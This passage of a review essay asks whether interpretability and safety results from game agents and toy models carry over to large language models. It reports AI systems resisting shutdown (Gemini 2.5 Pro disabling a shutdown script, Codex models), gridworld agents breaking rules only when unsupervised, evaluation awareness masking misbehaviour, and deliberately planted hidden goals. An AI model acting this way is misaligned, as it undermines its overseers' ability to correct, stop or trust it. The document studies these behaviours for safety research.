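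Pretraining on language apparently taught these models little that helped with Othello, and it often made them worse. It raised GPT-2's error rate on human games from 5.6% to 13.6%, although it lowered Mistral's slightly, from 4.2% to 3.3%.

Instead of probing for each square, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map W that turns one model's activations F₁ into another's, F₂, by minimizing

‖W F₁ − F₂‖

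They could find such maps even without specifying which activations belonged to the same game position, and they report up to 99% accuracy. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. The result shows that different models organize the game in similar ways, but their activations could also match because both models represent the list of moves similarly. Comparing a model's activations with the actual board, as the probes do, seems to me a more direct test of whether the model has an internal board.

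The experiment also provides little evidence about language models in ordinary use. It shows that these architectures can learn a board from moves, but not that models trained on general text form comparable maps.

### A map that can be read may still be wrong

Van Duijn and colleagues describe work on Llama-2 in which linear probes could read the coordinates of cities and landmarks, and the dates of historical figures and events, across a range of prompts. Linear probing therefore carried over from Othello models to a general language model. The probes found something more limited than the board representation found in Othello models, because a model can store where cities are without having a consistent map that it uses to answer questions about routes.

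In one study, models trained on Manhattan taxi rides predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when researchers introduced unlikely though valid detours. A street map reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. In a related study, models predicted planetary orbits accurately, but the force laws implied by their predictions did not generalize to new physics tasks as Newton's law does.

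Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT does better because its training data is more varied. In the taxi study, an Othello model trained on random games passed the tests for a coherent map, but one trained on human championship games failed. Random games reach a wider range of positions than games between good players, who, like sensible taxi drivers choosing routes, use only a small share of the options.

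Ordinary accuracy would not reveal this problem, because a model can be better at predicting its own kind of data and still have a worse map. When Yuan and Søgaard trained models on 20,000 human or random games, every model made fewer illegal predictions on human games than on random ones, presumably because human games are more predictable.

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish two senses of "world model". In the weak sense, a probe can decode the state of the world from the model. In the strong sense, the representation must also be coherent, affect behaviour and work in new situations. They conclude that language models mostly have world models in the weak sense. The strong result from Othello-GPT has therefore not carried over to general language models, although the probing method has.

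### Board games as an answer key for autoencoders

Because the true board is known, researchers can also use games to test interpretability methods. Sparse autoencoders are hard to evaluate on language models because nobody knows which features a good dictionary should contain. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training over 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and over 500 on a similar model trained on 16 million human chess games. They then checked the features against facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such facts, one for each combination of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares.

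Their first measure, coverage, looks for the single best feature for each fact:

coverage = average over all facts g of maxᵢ F₁(feature i, g)

The F₁ score combines precision, the share of a feature's activations for which the fact is true, with recall, the share of true cases in which the feature is active. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A feature counts as active when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum.

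Board reconstruction can use several features together to predict a fact about the board. The researchers first find all features that indicate the fact with at least 95% precision. On new games, they predict that the fact is true whenever any of those features is active, then compare the resulting board with the real one.

Suppose one feature is active for half of the positions with a knight on f3, another is active for the other half, and neither is active in any other position. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so coverage for this fact is only 0.67, but the two together reconstruct it perfectly.

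| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recovered most of the board, but they usually did not represent each fact with a single feature. Splitting, as in the example, could explain the gap between coverage and board reconstruction. Rare facts could also contribute, because they count as much as common ones in coverage but seldom affect a reconstructed board. The features tended to describe the board relative to the player about to move, so the autoencoders found the encoding that the first linear probes had missed, and did so without labels.

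The measures detect differences that older ones miss. Autoencoders with 8,192 features scored no better than those with 4,096 on the usual tests of reconstruction and sparsity, but they did better on coverage and board reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues also used the measures to evaluate p-annealing, a training method that gradually shifts the sparsity penalty from the sum of the feature activations towards a count of the active features. On coverage, it matched a design that requires more compute.

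Nobody seems to have tested whether autoencoder designs that do better on board games also do better on language models. The evidence is indirect and mixed. Linear probes beat autoencoders on both chess and Othello, and later comparisons on language models also found little advantage for autoencoders. This is not very surprising, since probes learn from labels for exactly the property in question. The benefit of a larger dictionary did not carry over to Ait Hou and Hwa's test on ambiguous words. A proper test would rank the same set of designs on both kinds of model and compare the rankings. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their measures apply only to chess and Othello, and only to facts that researchers thought to include.

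Researchers can also use Othello-GPT to check explanations of individual neurons against known answers. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted small decision trees that predict a neuron's activation from the board. In the fifth layer, the trees explained at least 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons detect that a move has become legal along a particular diagonal.

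Singh and colleagues checked such descriptions by switching off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell by 0.062 on average when that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.031 when a different pattern did. This suggests the neurons are fairly specific, but the network must have other ways of finding the same moves. The researchers released a tool that lists the neurons for a given rule, so others can check whether their own methods find the same neurons.

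### Language-model tools in game agents

Researchers have also studied game agents with methods that were already familiar in language-model research. Jenner and colleagues applied activation patching to Leela, and Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to it.

Sparse autoencoders have given less clear results in chess. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained one on Leela to compare positions after good and bad continuations. One part of the dictionary was meant for features that the two positions share, and the other for features that differ. Some features seem to respond to piece safety or rook threats, but Poupart picked these examples by hand.

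The numerical checks showed little of the separation that the design was supposed to produce. A linear probe for distinguishing good continuations from bad ones had an F₁ score of 0.566 with the features meant to differ and 0.537 with the shared ones. Poupart also found that some features had memorized particular continuations.

A simpler game gave clearer features. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, a small transformer sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, and its only feedback is whether each move was accepted. A good strategy is to try a move that fits one rule and switch to the other if the game rejects it. One autoencoder feature was active when the agent opened by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that was right about half the time. Another was active when the agent put a square in bucket 2, a move that was consistently correct.

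The overall scores are less impressive than these examples. The researchers selected features that each indicated a particular bucket with at least 80% precision. At least one of these features was active every time the agent chose that bucket, but when any of them was active, the agent chose it only 51% of the time. The autoencoder's training also rewarded it for predicting the agent's moves, so some features were bound to reflect the choice of bucket. The researchers did not test whether editing the features changed the agent's strategy.

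The logit lens has been easier to verify in chess because its output is a move, which an engine can evaluate. Someone must still interpret an autoencoder feature, even in a game where the board state is fully known.

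## When a small testbed tells us about a large model

Most people who study CoinRun or Sokoban hope to learn something that also holds for the systems people use. Researchers have long disagreed about when that hope is reasonable.

### The case for small testbeds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built nine small grid games at DeepMind to make the discussion of AI safety more concrete. Each game was meant to illustrate a single problem. They argued that such simple games are useful because learning in them is easy and few other factors can confuse the results.

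In one game, the agent can walk to a gold coin worth 50 points, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5. After drinking, it moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Leike and colleagues trained the same kind of agent with two learning rules. Q-learning estimates the reward available if the agent always makes its best move from then on. That estimate ignores the random moves the whisky causes, so the Q-learning agent drank it. Sarsa estimates the reward from what the agent actually does, including the random moves, so the Sarsa agent learned to avoid the flask. Because the agents differed only in their learning rule, the rule must explain why they behaved differently.

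Leike and colleagues also described the games as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple grid is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated world. They acknowledged that passing would not prove an agent safe, and that the games leave out every problem that comes from complexity. For a language model, even a failure is hard to interpret. A gridworld agent learns everything from the game, but a pretrained model may fail because the prompt never stated the objective, as in Çağatan and Zhao's experiments.

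A small network can also disprove a claim that something never happens. Earlier studies of learned algorithms had mostly used research networks trained on tasks that one simple algorithm can solve. Jenner and colleagues chose Leela partly because nobody had trained it to demonstrate look-ahead. They suggest that networks like Leela could also serve as testbeds for the risks of learned optimization.

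Biology offers an encouraging precedent. Some founders of molecular biology studied viruses that infect bacteria. Colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach them much about more complex organisms, but important findings did carry over. The analogy is limited because all living things share ancestors, and because biologists already knew a good deal about animals, which helped them decide what to look for in a virus.

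### The case against

Showing that a failure can happen is weak evidence of how common it is, especially if researchers set out to produce it. If a failure occurs in only 5% of the set-ups that someone might try, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one example to publish. So nobody can estimate the frequency of goal misgeneralization from examples that Shah and colleagues designed to produce it.

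Some tools also depend on things that only a toy environment can provide. In Keys and Chests, for example, the training method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked best when it used a program that solves every level.

Large models may also behave in ways that small ones never do. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) takes the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that "more is different", meaning that a change in quantity can produce new kinds of behavior, and applies it to machine learning. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, researchers had discussed it for years but saw only minor cases before 2025. Then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become much better at noticing tests, showed misaligned behavior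 in 0% of the company's existing ones. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

The 2017 gridworlds contained a simple version of this problem. In the Absent Supervisor game, both agents that Leike and colleagues trained learned to take a forbidden shortcut only when the supervisor was away. But those agents could observe whether the supervisor was there, while Sonnet 4.5 had to infer it from the scenario. The game illustrated the danger well, but it could not have shown when a model would become able to make that inference.

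The Google DeepMind team argues that toy models, tiny language models and artificially flawed models are so unlike frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". The team does not want all such work to stop, but it asks for stronger evidence that a project matters. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that the team now prefers work it can check on today's models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* asks more mildly that researchers work on problems that matter and not only on toy problems that illustrate a method.

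The team still credits at least one toy result, the linear board representation in Othello-GPT, which it cites as an example of how interpretability can suggest hypotheses that nobody would have thought of. It also concedes that undirected basic research may produce the most important insights. One commenter on the post asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. The team answers that more researchers already do such work out of curiosity than its value justifies.

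### From game agents to language models

In 2022, games and simple simulations were still standard for testing the safety of RL agents. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the gridworlds first among single-agent benchmarks, then Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. The two main papers on goal misgeneralization also appeared that year. One of them, from DeepMind, already included two language models, and Victoria Krakovna, who had co-written the gridworlds paper, worked on it. In 2023, some of the researchers who had steered the cheese-seeking maze agent also steered GPT-2.

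The shift probably happened mainly because researchers no longer needed a stand-in. By late 2025, Google DeepMind could point to reward hacking, deception and hints of scheming in actual language models, behaviors that earlier models had not shown.

Some researchers still use game agents to learn about language models. Brown and Young note that developers train frontier models in several stages, and that little is known about how those stages combine to shape a model's goals. They used mazes because they could vary the stages systematically across more than a hundred training histories, which nobody could afford to do with a frontier model.

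### Two off switches

One of the gridworlds has a recent counterpart in a language model. In the 2017 game, the agent must cross a corridor where, half the time, an interruption stops it for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by taking a longer route to step on a button. The designers wanted the agent to ignore the button, but using it earns more reward on average, and an actor-critic agent learned to use it.

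In the newer experiment, a language model solves math problems in a computer terminal. The prompt warns that the computer will shut down before the model finishes, and the model can disable the shutdown script. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

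The behavior looks the same in both cases, but fixing it took a different reward or learning rule for the gridworld agent and a clearer prompt for Gemini. Training that rewards finished tasks may still partly explain why Gemini sometimes put the math first. The research group Palisade also found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

### What makes two mechanisms the same

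*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) asks what would justify expecting a mechanism found in one language model to exist in another, if matching behavior is not enough. Changing a model's architecture, starting weights or training data might change the mechanism. The models that companies release are also not a representative sample of all possible models, so a mechanism could be common among them for reasons that don't apply to others. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in different models can correspond.

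| Correspondence | What the mechanisms have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in similar layers, by number or by relative depth |
| Relational | They connect to other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations |

Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary. The other kinds of correspondence add confidence that two mechanisms are alike. Induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it, correspond across models in most of these ways. In a text that has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, for instance, they favor "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". They appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training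 and similar relative depths, and they work together with heads that attend to the previous token. Trott suggests that induction heads are so widespread because repeating earlier sequences is an obvious way to predict the next token, which is what language models are trained to do. A CoinRun agent isn't trained to predict tokens, so there is no reason to expect it to have induction heads.

For an experiment, Trott chose a simpler mechanism, heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. If A(i, j) is the attention a head pays from token i to token j, its score on a text of n tokens is

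R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

An attention head's previous-token score is the average share of its attention that it gives to the previous token. In a text of four tokens, a head that gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.6. Trott calculated this score at 16 points in the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, for sizes of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and nine random seeds per size. Strong previous-token heads developed in all of them after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and the heads became stronger. The layer in which they appeared was less consistent. In the smallest model, it was usually layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

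The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. The largest of these models is only 29 times the size of the smallest, and all of them have the same design and training text. The step from a Sokoban network to a frontier model is far larger, and they share no training data.

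Planning shows how much is lost in that step. In both the Sokoban network and Qwen3's choice between "a" and "an", a representation of something later changes what the network does now. This is a loose functional correspondence, and researchers have not established any of the other four.

### Tools carried across 110 pairs of models

The best evidence that findings carry over between language models comes from *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (November 2026). Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues took directions that researchers had found in one model's activations and used them in another. They tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

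The method requires a map between the two models. The researchers gave both models the same prompts and fitted a linear regression that predicts the target's activations from the source's. They then used this map to translate, for example, a direction that makes the source refuse requests. To measure success, they compared it with the direction found in the target itself:

recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

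E₀ is the result without any direction, E_own with the target's own direction, and E_carried with the translated direction. If the target's own direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 80% and the translated one raises them to 60%, recovery is 75%.

| Tool | Map from ordinary questions | With prompts typical of the tool's task added |
|---|---|---|
| Making the model refuse | 54% | 102% |
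| Choosing correct answers, ARC | 16% | 88% |
| Choosing correct answers, TruthfulQA | 77% | 98% |

The added prompts had no labels, and 16 harmful and 16 harmless ones were enough for refusal. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. Model size hardly mattered, since a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked in a 70-billion-parameter one with 101% recovery.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences by how well the map's training data cover the tool. If δ is the tool's direction in the source model, X the source's activations on the training prompts, with their average subtracted, and λ the strength of the regression's penalty on large weights, then

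coverage = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

The less the training data vary in a direction, the more S shrinks the tool along it. Suppose a tool consists of two equal parts at right angles, and the data vary a lot along the first but not at all along the second. If S keeps 90% of the first part and none of the second, coverage is 0.9/√2, or about 0.64, and the map loses half of the tool. In the refusal experiments, recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8. A map fitted only on math problems recovered 2%.

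This does not show that anything transfers from game agents. All the models in the study are transformers trained on text, and the map requires both models to process the same inputs, which a CoinRun agent and a language model cannot do. A chess network and a language model could both process chess positions, but a map fitted on those would cover only chess, so it should carry almost nothing about how the language model refuses a request or plans a rhyme. The study also tested only simple linear tools, not sparse-autoencoder features or circuits.

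The results support using a small language model as a stand-in for a large one, at least for properties that correspond to a single direction. The practical gain depends on the tool. The same 32 prompts are enough to find a refusal direction in the target itself, with 97% recovery, but for judging correct answers, the translated tools did better than anything the researchers could build in the target without labels.

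### What differs, and which claims it affects

Pretraining should matter most for claims about goals and planning. A language model's knowledge of what people want should often favor the intended goal, but pretraining also teaches misleading associations, such as the one between keys and progress. Pretraining probably removes some of the pressure to plan, as Hanna and Ameisen suggest, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during pretraining.

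Stating the goal in words mainly affects goal misgeneralization. An instruction can in principle specify which of two goals is right, even if the two always coincided in training. But this works only if the model has learned to use the instruction, and robot policies that followed the camera angle instead had not.

More varied training data should make a model less likely to learn the wrong goal, because more examples distinguish the intended goal from its proxies. But varied data also contains more rare features, which by the reasoning behind superposition should make single neurons respond to a greater mix of features. Results from a game with a few kinds of objects may therefore exaggerate the problem of wrong goals and understate the problem of mixed neurons.

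Architecture matters most for how a network plans and where researchers can find the plan. Leela's attention works in both directions between squares, and its input already includes the square where a later move will land. A language model can attend only to earlier tokens and has no position for a word it has not yet written. It must store a plan at another position, such as a line break, and that position may differ between models.

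Foundation models also go through several stages of training, which adds a source of wrong goals that a CoinRun agent lacks. Agents in Brown and Young's mazes still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. If language models behave similarly, a correct reward in the last stage may not remove a goal learned in an earlier one. The maze agents learned only one or two goals, though, and all had the same architecture.

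The warning about saliency maps should depend least on these differences. Three saliency methods can give conflicting results even for a two-input formula that involves no training, so the problem is in the methods, and a larger network does not remove it.

### Deliberately flawed language models

Many safety researchers now use language models as model organisms. They train a particular flaw into a model, often by fine-tuning it on artificial documents, and then study the flaw or test whether others can detect it. Such a model shares a frontier model's general design, pretraining and ability to follow instructions, so it avoids most of the ways a game agent differs from a frontier model, but the way it acquired the flaw is still artificial.

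Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Google DeepMind considers this a good test of interpretability because the organizers know the goal and can check the investigators' answers. But it also notes that the investigators received a dataset with some obviously suspicious fine-tuning documents, so some of the successful solutions were little more than an elaborate text search. A model that picked up a dangerous goal by accident would probably not come with documents describing it.

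The CoinRun agent learned its wrong goal through ordinary training, so that experiment is evidence about how wrong goals arise. In the hidden-goal experiment, researchers planted the language model's goal, which tests whether people can find such a goal but not whether one would develop naturally. A planted flaw may also be shallower than a natural one, as OpenAI's experiment with documents about badly behaved AI systems suggests.

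Google DeepMind counts model organisms among the artificial settings that need extra justification. It supports building them to study one specific property, but is less enthusiastic about trying to build a general stand-in for a misaligned future model.

### Judging a toy result

To judge whether a result from a small agent might apply to a large model, a reader can first check whether the large model has what the mechanism depends on. In the toy model of superposition, the mechanism requires rare features and more features than neurons, and language models plausibly meet both conditions. The Sokoban network builds its paths by passing activity between neighboring squares of a stored board. A language model has no such board, so if it plans, it probably does so differently.

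It also helps if someone predicted the result in advance. A theory from 2016 implied that certain learning algorithms would be indifferent to interruptions, and an agent of that type was indifferent to them in the off-switch game. Leike and colleagues first had to change their code, though, so that the agent learned from the move it actually made instead of the one it had originally chosen. Brown and Young fitted their model of goal learning only to agents trained on a single goal, and it then successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. Both predictions were about small agents, however. A claim about language models needs support from a prediction about language models, such as the still untested one that mixture-of-experts models have less superposition.

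Google DeepMind adds that a prediction should be about the model's behavior, not just about other interpretability findings. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, which anyone can check.

Finally, researchers should be able to make the same measurement on both systems. The measurement should include an intervention that distinguishes the possible causes of a behavior, such as changing the reward in one run and the instructions in another. The two off-switch experiments show that counting the behavior is not enough, because both systems could show it equally often for different reasons.

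The CoinRun result about rare examples is a good candidate for such a test. Any model that learns from examples could benefit from a few examples that separate the intended goal from its proxy, even if the share it needs differs from the 2% that helped in CoinRun. Researchers could predict that a robot policy will follow the camera angle much less once 10% of its demonstrations break the link between angle and task, then fine-tune a series of policies to check. If the policies kept following the camera angle, the lesson from CoinRun would be much weaker than it seems.
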